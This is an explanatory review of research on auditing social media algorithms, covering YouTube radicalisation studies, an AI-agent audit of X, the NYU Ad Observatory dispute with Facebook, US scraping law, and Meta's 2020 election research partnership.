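Only 1.0% of participants had a sequence that met all four conditions and ended on an extremist channel. That is about a dozen people, so the estimate is rough. Even a share this small may matter, because 1% of YouTube's more than 250 million American users would be more than 2.5 million people.

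The last two conditions treat a subscription as proof that the person already wanted the content, but a recommendation may have led to the subscription years before. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which reports experiments with altered recommendations, notes that Chen's results do not rule this out. Chen and colleagues call their figures a lower bound and point out that the people most at risk may have been radicalised before the 2019 changes.

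The researchers have some evidence that people's attitudes came before their viewing. Most participants had answered questions about women and race in a 2018 survey. The researchers' model predicts that a person with the lowest score for hostile sexism would have watched alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week in 2020, and a person with the highest score for 383 minutes. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 76 to 1,933 minutes. Since YouTube was recommending videos well before 2018, the survey cannot show where the attitudes came from.

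### What the recommender adds

Haroon's study used puppets and Chen's used real users, but neither compared real users with matching bots that simply followed YouTube's recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Hosseinmardi had also led the study of browsing records.

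The team chose 125 viewing histories, each 120 videos long, from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. They deliberately picked many heavy viewers of far-right videos, whose histories made up about 1% of those available but 93 of the 125 chosen.

For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the first 60 videos in order, spending half as long on each one as the real person had, up to ten minutes. YouTube therefore had the same information about all four. One bot, the control, then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three each chose videos by a rule instead. One always took the "up next" video, one picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. Because YouTube's recommendations are partly random, the team repeated the experiment two or three times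 for most histories.

The comparison is then a subtraction:

user's preference = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

On the team's scale, 0 is the political centre, positive numbers are to the right, and anything above 0.16 counts as far right. Suppose a woman has watched a lot of far-right videos, and the next four she chose scored 0.30, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20, an average of 0.20. A bot with the same history follows the "up next" recommendations and gets videos that score 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.00, an average of 0.10. The difference is 0.20 − 0.10 = +0.10, so her own choices took her further right than the recommender would have. If the bot had averaged 0.25, the difference would be −0.05, and the recommender would have been pushing her towards the extreme.

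In the real experiment, the difference was positive for all three rules. The baseline estimates were modest, at 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the random sidebar choice and 0.047 for the homepage. But each additional far-right video among the first 60 increased the difference by 0.002 to 0.003, so 30 more of them increased it by 0.06 to 0.09. The recommender had little effect for centrist viewers. The difference did not change as the bots continued, which is evidence against a gradual move toward more extreme videos. A further experiment with viewers of far-left videos gave similar results.

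The browsing study had found that people who watched a few far-right videos in quick succession went on to watch more of them. These bursts seem to reflect a change in what the person wanted, rather than the recommender overreacting to a brief interest. When the bots replayed such bursts, the rule-following bots moved away from partisan videos, while the real people had continued watching them.

A second experiment measured how long YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos after a viewer switches to centrist ones. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then videos from a centrist's. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. When the bots started with 120 videos from the far-right viewer's history instead of 30, the sidebar changed just as quickly but the homepage changed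 more slowly.

The experiment has practical limits. The team replayed months of viewing in two or three days, scored channels rather than individual videos, and had no data from phones. Chen's extension did not cover phones either.

The experiment compares a person who picks among YouTube's suggestions and other sources with a bot that accepts suggestions blindly. The formula's "preference" is not what a person would watch on a YouTube without recommendations, because real people chose some of the control bot's 60 videos from YouTube's suggestions, and years on the platform may have shaped their taste.

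That distinction matters because people are selective about which recommendations they follow. When Chen's participants were watching an extremist video, 54% of the recommendations they saw were for alternative or extremist videos, but 74% of the recommendations they followed were. The formula attributes all of that difference to the user, even though YouTube recommended the videos.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

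Much of the disagreement arises because the teams measured different things. Haroon and colleagues measured what YouTube offers, Chen and colleagues compared that with what people watch, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues estimated the difference between a person's choices and the system's. In the invented example, a sock puppet audit would measure only the bot's average of 0.10 and show that YouTube recommends right-wing videos to right-wing viewers. A browsing study would measure only the woman's average of 0.20 and show that she watches far-right videos. Both findings would be correct, but neither would show whether the recommender had changed what she watched.

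The browsing records end in 2019, the year of YouTube's changes, so they mostly describe the old system. Chen's data come from 2020, Haroon and colleagues had deposited theirs by July 2022, and the counterfactual bots ran in early 2023. YouTube's changes could therefore explain why these later studies found less than the early critics had feared, but not why the later studies differ from each other.

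There is fairly good evidence that YouTube has not, on average, pushed desktop users in the United States towards extreme videos since 2019. The evidence is much weaker for the small number of people who are easily drawn in, because an average can hide effects on them. Tufekci's 2018 claim about the pre-2019 system remains largely untested.

### Whether sock puppets behave like people

Haroon's sock puppets watched each training video for 30 seconds and then followed every recommendation. Few people use YouTube this way, and Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their results show what would happen if users always followed the recommendations.

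*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) used even simpler bots, with no viewing history, to examine YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Each bot opened the section and let autoplay move it through four more videos, without watching any of them. This is a reasonable way to learn what YouTube recommends to new visitors, but not to regular viewers. Ng, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2023), in *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines*, found that neither clean browsers nor YouTube's API was a valid substitute for the recommendations real users get. Scripts do only what their authors anticipated, but they can do more than follow autoplay. Those in *Empire Amplifier* searched, watched videos and recorded recommendations from the homepage, search results, autoplay and sidebar.

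Researchers have begun to replace the scripts with AI agents that look at each item and decide what to do. *PersonaAct* (2026) simulates users of short-video apps and argues that agents working from text alone miss the cues that hold people's attention in a video. The most detailed test on a live platform, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (July 2026), used agents that browsed X (formerly Twitter), not YouTube.

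The researchers wrote 14 personas, using US census data for age, sex, race, education and location, and a Pew Research Center classification for political views. They ran 80 accounts on X for each persona. For 24 days from the US election of 5 November 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o model read each post and chose to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Twenty of each persona's accounts were the baseline, and the other three groups of 20 gave X a different age, gender or location. The model's instructions stayed the same, so a persona written as a young woman would behave as one even when its profile gave an older age. The accounts split their time between X's algorithmic "For You" feed and the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order.

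The team checked its AI classification of posts against 200 posts labelled by hand. It did not check whether the agents behaved like real users, arguing that this was unnecessary. If two groups of accounts have the same instructions and differ only in the age they display, any odd behaviour by GPT-4o affects both groups, so a difference between their feeds should come from X's response to the age. The agents only have to be realistic enough for X to personalise their feeds.

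Toxic posts were 39% more common in "For You" than in "Following", where they made up 3.9% of posts. Right-leaning posts were 23% more common in "For You", while left-leaning posts showed no clear change. The increase in toxic posts was 80% for left-leaning personas, but there was no clear increase for right-leaning ones. Changing the displayed age, gender or location had no reliable effect across all personas together. Within single personas, 26 of 252 effects were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. X therefore seems to respond to these details differently for different users, but the experiment was too small to show which of the 26 effects are real.

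The argument that realism is unnecessary holds for the comparisons of age, gender and location. It is weaker for the comparison between feeds, because GPT-4o's likes and follows helped shape what "For You" showed. The researchers accept that this could affect the size of the results. Their instructions also encouraged the agents to react to at least one post in five, unlike people who only read. All the accounts were new, and the study ran in the weeks after a presidential election, which are not typical.

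Counterfactual bots replay the viewing histories of real people, so their choices reflect real tastes, but while replaying a history they can't choose a recommended video that wasn't in it. An AI agent can respond to whatever the platform recommends, but nobody has yet shown that it chooses the same videos a person would.

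## NYU's Ad Observatory and the legal risks of collecting data without permission

Auditors who doubt that bots behave like people can record what real people see, as Chen and colleagues did on YouTube. Researchers at New York University (NYU) recorded the political ads that people saw on Facebook, and in August 2021 Facebook closed the researchers' accounts.

Facebook's Ad Library is a public archive of ads about elections, politics and social issues. Advertisers must declare these ads and say who paid for them, and the archive holds them for seven years. Other ads drop out as soon as they stop running, so a political ad that the campaign doesn't declare and Facebook's checks miss leaves no lasting public record. The archive has also lost ads through faults. Almost half of the British ads in it disappeared a few days before the UK general election of December 2019, according to AlgorithmWatch,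 a Berlin group that investigates automated systems.

### What the volunteers' ads showed

The NYU team wrote a browser extension, Ad Observer, that copied the ads Facebook and YouTube showed to each volunteer. It recorded the advertiser's name, the text and image, and Facebook's explanation of why the volunteer was seeing the ad, which might be that the advertiser had asked to reach "married men". The team combined these records with Facebook's own data and ran a public website, the Ad Observatory, where anyone could look up who was advertising and how.

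In *Testimony of Laura Edelson, NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy*, Edelson (2021) told a US congressional subcommittee that the project had 16,000 volunteers. Their data showed that more than 100,000 political ads were missing from the archive Facebook gave researchers. Facebook had left out some kinds of ad on purpose, including ads from organisations it counted as news publishers and posts that advertisers paid influencers to make.

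The figure of 100,000 is a minimum, and it can't be used to work out what share of political ads Facebook missed. The volunteers chose to take part, and the extension recorded only what appeared in their browsers. An auditor needs something closer to a full list of ads to estimate an error rate.

Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook’s Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, built such a list without the volunteers. From July 2020 to February 2021 they scraped the Ad Library's website, which lists every running ad, political or not. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 advertisers. Within two weeks of an ad's first appearance, Facebook had flagged 72,678 of them as political ads that the advertiser had failed to declare. It had missed another 116,963 from advertisers that were clearly political. Three of the researchers checked 300 of the flagged American ads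 by hand and judged that 55% were not political.

Two standard measures describe this performance:

precision = correctly flagged ads / all flagged ads

recall = correctly flagged ads / all undeclared political ads

If 55% of the flagged ads were flagged by mistake, 32,487 were flagged correctly. Precision is then 32,487/72,678, or 0.45, and recall is 32,487/(32,487 + 116,963), or 0.22, meaning Facebook caught about one in five of the undeclared political ads that got past its first review. The precision calculation favors Facebook because it counts as correct the 23% of the sample on which the researchers could not agree. It also applies an American error rate to the whole world. Neither measure includes ads that Facebook stopped before they ran.

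Le Pochat and colleagues scraped their list of ads from the Ad Library, so they had to trust that it included every running ad. Donated ads do not have this weakness, and the researchers suggested that ads collected from users could help test whether the library was complete.

### Facebook's privacy argument

Facebook warned the NYU team in the summer of 2020, before the extension came out, that it would break Facebook's terms of service. In October it gave the team 45 days to stop. They continued, and Facebook disabled their accounts on 3 August 2021. Clark (2021) explained the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*. He wrote that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames, links to profiles and targeting explanations, some of which were not public, and that it collected data about users who had not installed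 it or consented. Facebook had offered the team its own, more complete data on ad targeting in the 2020 election, but they declined.

Edelson replied that the "users" were advertisers, such as ExxonMobil or Joe Biden's presidential campaign, and that Facebook treats all ads as public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported her account in *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*. It had reviewed the extension twice before recommending it, and found that the extension did not collect personal posts or information about friends, and that volunteers shared demographic details only if they chose to.

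On this evidence Edelson has the stronger argument, though Facebook's complaint has some merit. Private individuals also buy political ads, and an ad's disclosure can include the buyer's legal name, but Facebook publishes that name itself. The data Facebook offered could not replace the extension either, because Facebook's list of political ads leaves out the ones it failed to identify. *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*, an article by academics about an earlier Facebook research scheme, argues more broadly that a platform that picks which research to support will tend to shut out its critics.

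Clark had also written that Facebook acted "in line with" its privacy programme under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC had strengthened that order after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Two days after Clark's statement, Levine (2021), the acting head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. The letter, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, called it "inaccurate" to suggest that the order required Facebook's action. The order allowed Facebook to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. By then Facebook had conceded the point, telling Wired that the researchers had broken the company's own privacy terms, which it wrote in response to the order, according to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing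 it in researcher ban*.

The letter removed Facebook's legal excuse, but it did not require the company to restore the researchers' access. Levine wrote that settling individual disputes was not the agency's role. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research* acknowledges that the extension increased Facebook's exposure under the order, but notes that every other outside use of Facebook data did too, including constant commercial scraping. It asks why the company chose to act in this case.

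The extension kept collecting data after Facebook closed the accounts because it ran in volunteers' browsers, as The Markup, a news organisation with a similar project, noted at the time. But the team lost access to the Ad Library's API and to CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public posts. Facebook had therefore left the supposed privacy problem in place and cut the researchers off from data it considered safe. In August 2026 the extension was still available, but NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy had not updated the Firefox version since November 2022, and it had 471 users.

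### The Instagram project

AlgorithmWatch had started a similar project in March 2020. About 1,500 volunteers installed a browser add-on that copied their Instagram feeds so the group could study which posts Instagram put first. It concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures showing their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians were likely to reach more people if their posts contained no text. Facebook, which owns Instagram, denied both claims. AlgorithmWatch acknowledged that it had been unable to carry out a precise audit.

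In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its ban on automated collection, and that Facebook would have to move to "more formal engagement" if they did not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. A Facebook spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation, "We did not threaten to sue them". On 13 July AlgorithmWatch ended the project and deleted its data, saying it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars.

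Facebook also argued that the add-on broke the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, because the feeds contained pictures from people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch answered that its server deleted such data on arrival. This was a good safeguard, but receiving and deleting personal data still counts as processing under the GDPR, so the group would have needed a lawful basis. No court considered the question. Facebook's dispute with NYU never reached a judgment either, so American auditors have had to work out their legal position from cases involving other parties.

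### Hacking law

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Under the Act, it is a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. Companies can also sue under it, but usually only if they have lost at least $5,000. The Act does not define "authorization". If authorization depends on a website's terms of service, a researcher who breaks those terms by opening a fake account could go to prison.

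In 2016 Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper had warned of this risk, sued the US government together with other researchers. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, planned to create fictitious job-seekers and employers on hiring websites to test for discrimination. In March 2020 the judge in *Sandvig v. Barr* held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the CFAA. Because the plan was therefore legal, he dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protects such research. The ruling favored the researchers, but it came from a trial court and does not bind other judges.

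The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database he was allowed to use only for work. The Court ruled six to three that this did not violate the CFAA. A person exceeds authorised access by entering files or databases that are closed to them, and looking at open ones for a bad reason is not enough. However, the Court left undecided, in a footnote, whether a contract can close off part of a computer or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can.

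In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors that breaking a website's terms was not enough to justify charges, and gave fictional accounts on hiring sites as an example. The policy makes prosecuting an auditor unlikely, but the department can change it, and it does not affect lawsuits by companies.

*hiQ v. LinkedIn* began after the start-up hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs, and LinkedIn ordered it to stop. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where most of the big platforms are based, found that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not count as access "without authorization". The court was ruling on a temporary order, before any trial.

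Personalised feeds are not public, because users have to log in to see them. In 2016 the same court had ruled that users' permission did not entitle the company Power Ventures to keep logging in to Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. By that reasoning, a warning letter like the one NYU received could make a lawful project unlawful. A browser extension differs in one respect, because the volunteer's browser fetches the page and the researchers never connect to Facebook's servers to get it.

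A ruling in August 2026 makes that distinction look stronger. Amazon had won an order stopping an AI tool made by Perplexity from buying things on Amazon for its users. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order, finding that Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of hacking law, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. Commentary in Techdirt's *9th circuit* archive says that a person does the accessing, but that it is hard to decide which person. If that person is the user, the ruling should help both data donation and audits by AI agents that work through a volunteer's account. But this ruling also came before trial, and it concerned shopping rather than audits.

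### Contract claims

As the threat from hacking law has receded, contract law has become the larger risk. Seven months after hiQ won on appeal, the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by having contractors use fake accounts. The companies then settled, with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and an order to stop. The contract ruling matters more to auditors than the better-known hacking ruling, because anyone who runs sock puppets has accepted a platform's terms many times.

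In January 2024, Meta lost a contract claim in *Meta v. Bright Data*, its case against a company that sells scraped data. The judge held that Facebook's and Instagram's terms, as then written, did not forbid Bright Data to collect public pages while logged out. Meta dropped the rest of the case the following month. The decision protects people who scrape public pages, but not auditors who need to log in. A platform can also rewrite its terms, and AlgorithmWatch noted that Facebook needed to give only 30 days' notice to do so.

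X sued Bright Data as well, and a different judge dismissed its complaint in May 2024. Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) explains that the dismissal was based partly on copyright law. X did not own its users' posts, and the judge would not let it use contract law to control who copied them. X also claimed harm to its servers but described no real harm. A company that could prove such harm would have a better case, so auditors have a legal reason to scrape slowly.

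The case closest to auditing is *X v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The Center, a non-profit, had scraped posts for reports accusing X of tolerating hate speech. X sued in July 2023, claiming that the reports had driven away advertisers and cost it tens of millions of dollars. In March 2024 the judge dismissed the suit, writing that the "case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech", as Kolodny reported for CNBC in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X had alleged a breach of contract, but it sought damages for the effect of the Center's criticism. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* describes the argument that it and other civil liberties groups made to the court, that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism.

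X appealed. At a hearing in 2026 the Ninth Circuit's judges seemed sceptical, with one questioning the claim for contract damages and another doubting that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. No decision had been reported by early December 2026. Even if the Center wins, a platform could still sue over the scraping itself and ask for a small sum or an order to stop and delete the data, which would be enough to end most audits. Platforms can also act without going to court, as Facebook did when it closed the NYU accounts.

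### Other people's data

The platforms' privacy argument serves their own interests, but it is sometimes valid. A person who agrees to share their feed cannot consent for everyone else who appears in it. Ad Observer copied ads from paying advertisers who wanted an audience, whereas an Instagram feed may include photographs of a friend's children that she posted to a private account. A single rule for "scraping" treats both kinds of project alike, even though collecting feeds requires much stronger safeguards than collecting ads.

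The Cambridge Analytica scandal began with data collected by Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University. He made a personality quiz app for Facebook and described it as research. About 270,000 people installed it, but Facebook then let apps collect data about users' friends as well, so the app reached up to 87 million people. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica. GDELT Project's *Why Are Academics Upset With Facebook's New Privacy Rules?* notes that a Cambridge University ethics panel rejected his Facebook research because it lacked informed consent.

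Defenders of Ad Observer can fairly say that Kogan, unlike them, took friends' data and passed it on. He did so through an interface that Facebook provided, so the platform's permission protected nobody. *Why you should care about privacy policy*, by a researcher who had used the same kind of access, recalls that its scope was "startling" and that a colleague chose to delete whatever they did not need. But the episode also shows that the label "research" is little guide to what will happen to the data.

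Some researchers had worked on these problems before the scandal broke. In *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017) describe Robin, a browser plug-in that monitored the personalised news, ads and other content people saw. To limit what the researchers could see of a volunteer's browsing, Robin used a list of approved websites, with a form for justifying each addition. They argued that society did not know what information people were getting from personalised services, and that the need to find out had to be weighed against the intrusion.

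### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour protects people from legal action if they meet set conditions. In August 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, asked Facebook to add one to its terms. The safe harbour would have covered certain kinds of journalism and research, with protections for users' privacy and for the platform (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2020). Facebook did not adopt it. Mozilla, which supported the idea, already makes exceptions for good-faith security research on its own products.

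After losing her account, Edelson asked Congress for a law. In December 2021 a group of senators published a draft of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would have legally protected researchers and journalists who scraped platforms, collected donated data or used research accounts, as long as they safeguarded people's privacy. Bills of the same name introduced in 2022 and 2023 did not pass.

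Privacy groups have reason to be wary of such laws. When Facebook planned to share data with academics studying elections, the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that users had not consented and that the FTC's order contained "no exception for third-party research", according to MediaPost's *FTC Urged To Stop Facebook From Sharing Data With Researchers*. Facebook replied that the data would be public, aggregated or stripped of identifying details. Levine's later letter shows that the FTC was more open to research than the Center was, but the Center's point about consent also applies to other people who appear in a donated feed.

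Deciding who qualifies is also hard. A law that protected only university researchers would have excluded AlgorithmWatch but protected Kogan. Conditions on how people handle data would work better than conditions on who they are. A law could require a project to publish its code, discard bystanders' data and submit to outside review, most of which the NYU team had done voluntarily. Platforms could also reasonably limit the load that scrapers put on their servers.

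Edelson acknowledged that a safe harbour would not by itself give researchers any data. One that only blocked lawsuits would not have saved her account either, so a useful law would also have to stop platforms from closing accounts in retaliation. The EU now takes the position that eligible researchers may scrape public data under the DSA. The United States has no comparable law, so auditors there still depend on court rulings that mostly concern commercial scrapers and on platforms tolerating their work.

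## Meta's partnership with academics on the 2020 US election

An auditor can avoid the legal risks of scraping and data donation by asking the platform for its data, but then has to trust what the platform supplies. In 2018 Facebook launched Social Science One, a scheme for sharing data with academics. Its main dataset covered every link that users had shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. It gave totals for views, clicks, shares and reactions, along with users' country, age, gender and political leaning, according to *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, a follow-up to a study that had relied on the dataset.

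In September 2021 Facebook told researchers that the US figures it had given them left out everyone whose political leaning it could not detect, about half of its US users. By then, researchers had used the data for two years in numerous studies of misinformation, as Alba (2021) reported in the New York Times. Facebook had given them only totals, so they could not count the users themselves. Their findings described people who engaged with politics on Facebook, who may see quite different links from everyone else.

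In August 2020 Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, announced a more ambitious project, a study of how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes during that year's presidential election (Facebook, 2020). Joshua Tucker of NYU and Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin, who both chaired Social Science One committees, led the outside team and chose 15 more researchers. With Meta's help they could randomly assign thousands of consenting users to altered feeds and survey them before and after, which is very hard for outsiders to do alone.

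### Who controlled the research

Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company, a decision Tucker called "crucial to our independence" in an interview for Kurt Wagner's *Facebook researchers study 2020 election* (2020). An academic was always the lead author and had the final say over the analysis and the text. Meta could object to anything that threatened users' privacy or broke its legal obligations, but it had agreed not to block a paper because of its findings.

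Only Meta held the raw data. The academics could have gotten access to it by becoming temporary employees, as researchers who work with social media companies often do, but that would have meant taking Meta's money. Instead, they checked the code and sometimes watched on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it.

Before any data were available, the team filed its analysis plans with a public registry, a practice called preregistration. This stops researchers from trying many analyses and reporting the one they like best. It also made it harder for anyone at Meta to influence an analysis after seeing the results. But preregistration did not prevent Meta from changing the feed that the researchers were studying.

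### Large changes to the feed

The three best-known experiments each lasted three months, around the election of 3 November 2020. Meta recruited participants by placing invitations at the top of people's feeds. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that 193,880 of the 14.6 million Facebook users who saw an invitation, or 1.3%, agreed to take part. In one experiment, participants whose feeds stayed the same spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average user.

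In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from "untrustworthy" sources, which fact-checkers had flagged at least twice, rose by more than two-thirds, and the share of uncivil content fell by almost half.

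In the second experiment, the researchers removed every reshared post from some users' Facebook feeds. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that these users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan stories. They also knew less about recent news, though the researchers were unsure whether this would hold for Facebook users in general.

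Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea that people live in political echo chambers. Meta's software estimated whether users, their friends, and the pages and groups they followed were liberal or conservative. For half of the 23,377 participants, Facebook then moved posts from sources on the user's own side down the feed. The average person in the unaltered group saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The average person in the altered group saw 255, with 92 from like-minded sources. Most of the difference went to sources with no clear leaning, and the share from the opposing side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%. People in the altered group also reacted to the like-minded posts they still saw at a higher rate than their earlier behavior predicted, which partly offset the reduction.

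None of the three experiments detected a change in political polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including extremity of views, belief in false claims and affective polarisation, which is the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other one.

### What three months can rule out

A null result is more informative when the experiment could detect small effects. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight attitudes. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. If it were 20 points on a 100-point scale, the experiment would have ruled out a shift of 2.4 points or more, but not a shift of one point.

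The experiment was more sensitive for affective polarisation, where the smallest effect it could reliably detect among its participants was 0.019 standard deviations. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by only 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, or about 0.005 every three months. So even if like-minded posts had caused the whole national increase, and removing them undid the damage at the same speed, the experiment could not have reliably detected the effect. The result is good evidence against a fast effect, and against adjusting the feed as a quick remedy, but it provides almost no evidence for or against a slow effect.

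Seeing fewer like-minded posts might also calm people less than seeing more would inflame them, and the researchers tested only a reduction, for ethical reasons. Changing one person's feed does not change the friends, newspapers and politicians around that person, who may be responding to what spreads on Facebook. The team looked for groups that reacted more strongly than average, but none of its 272 subgroup estimates was statistically significant.

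In another experiment from the same autumn, researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on each platform, but neither result was significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. People who left Facebook knew less about the news. This experiment, published in 2024, also can't rule out an effect that takes years to build up. An independent experiment on X did find that the feed algorithm moved users' opinions to the right, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*.

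### "Independence by permission"

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's independent observer. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and held 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and the academic team's staff. In an article published in Science alongside the first papers, he concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project should not be a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta.

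Wagner explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta let the academics switch existing features on or off, but not invent new ones that might reduce polarisation. The academics also had to know what to ask for. One team wanted network data, showing who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, since another team was using some. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

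Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers suggested finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. There was an innocent reason for this order, since experiments are quicker to analyse than a map of everything people saw on Facebook, and the academics agreed to it. Still, the first headlines were about how little Facebook's algorithm had changed people's minds.

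Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described the academics as having "full operational and intellectual independence". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the results as further evidence that its platforms' key features do not on their own cause harmful polarisation. Meta had wanted to release his statement before the papers, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly. Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond the findings. The academics' summary, in UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), gave equal prominence to the algorithm's very large influence on what people see.

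The academics responded to the criticism by saying that they had controlled the analysis and learned things they could not have learned otherwise. They told Times Higher Education, in *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023), that the project showed the value of opening such data to researchers. But people involved in the project also warned against basing future collaborations on the same terms, so the dispute is more about how to conduct future research than about the quality of the papers. Wagner wanted researchers to have the raw data and company employees to have legal protection if they share what they know.

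### The emergency measures

In the weeks around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, many meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The paper on the chronological feed did not mention them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the measures had altered the experiment's control group, which kept the ordinary algorithmic feed.

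Bagchi and colleagues used Facebook's dataset of shared links, the kind Social Science One had distributed, and an outside organisation's ratings of news sites. They found that the share of news views on Facebook that went to untrustworthy sites fell by about 24% after 3 November and stayed lower until March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Some of that gap may therefore have come from the emergency measures.

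A rough calculation suggests that the measures widened the gap between the two feeds' shares of untrustworthy content from about 32% to 41%. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's average was 59. Suppose the measures cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% from 3 November, for 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and did not affect the chronological feed. Without them, the algorithmic feed would have averaged about 68. On these assumptions, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed.

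The assumptions are shaky because Bagchi and colleagues measured all of Facebook, not just the experiment's participants, and a surge of election falsehoods could have affected their estimate. Some measures also seem to have started before 3 November. Another paper from the project found that views of the most widely reshared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024) notes that a leaked congressional committee memo had revealed some details, but that the public still knew very little about what the measures did.

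Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that readers should not apply the result to other periods. They stood by their conclusions and had already warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Meta said it had been open about the measures. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Wagner recalled that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the research team did not discuss them much.

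Both sides have a point, because the experiment measured a difference:

measured effect = result with the chronological feed − result with the algorithm then in use

Random assignment makes this comparison fair, since both groups lived through the same election and differed only in their feeds. But if Meta changes the algorithm, the second term changes, and so does the measured effect, even though the chronological feed works as before. A placebo stays the same throughout a drug trial, whereas the control group here used a product that Meta kept altering.

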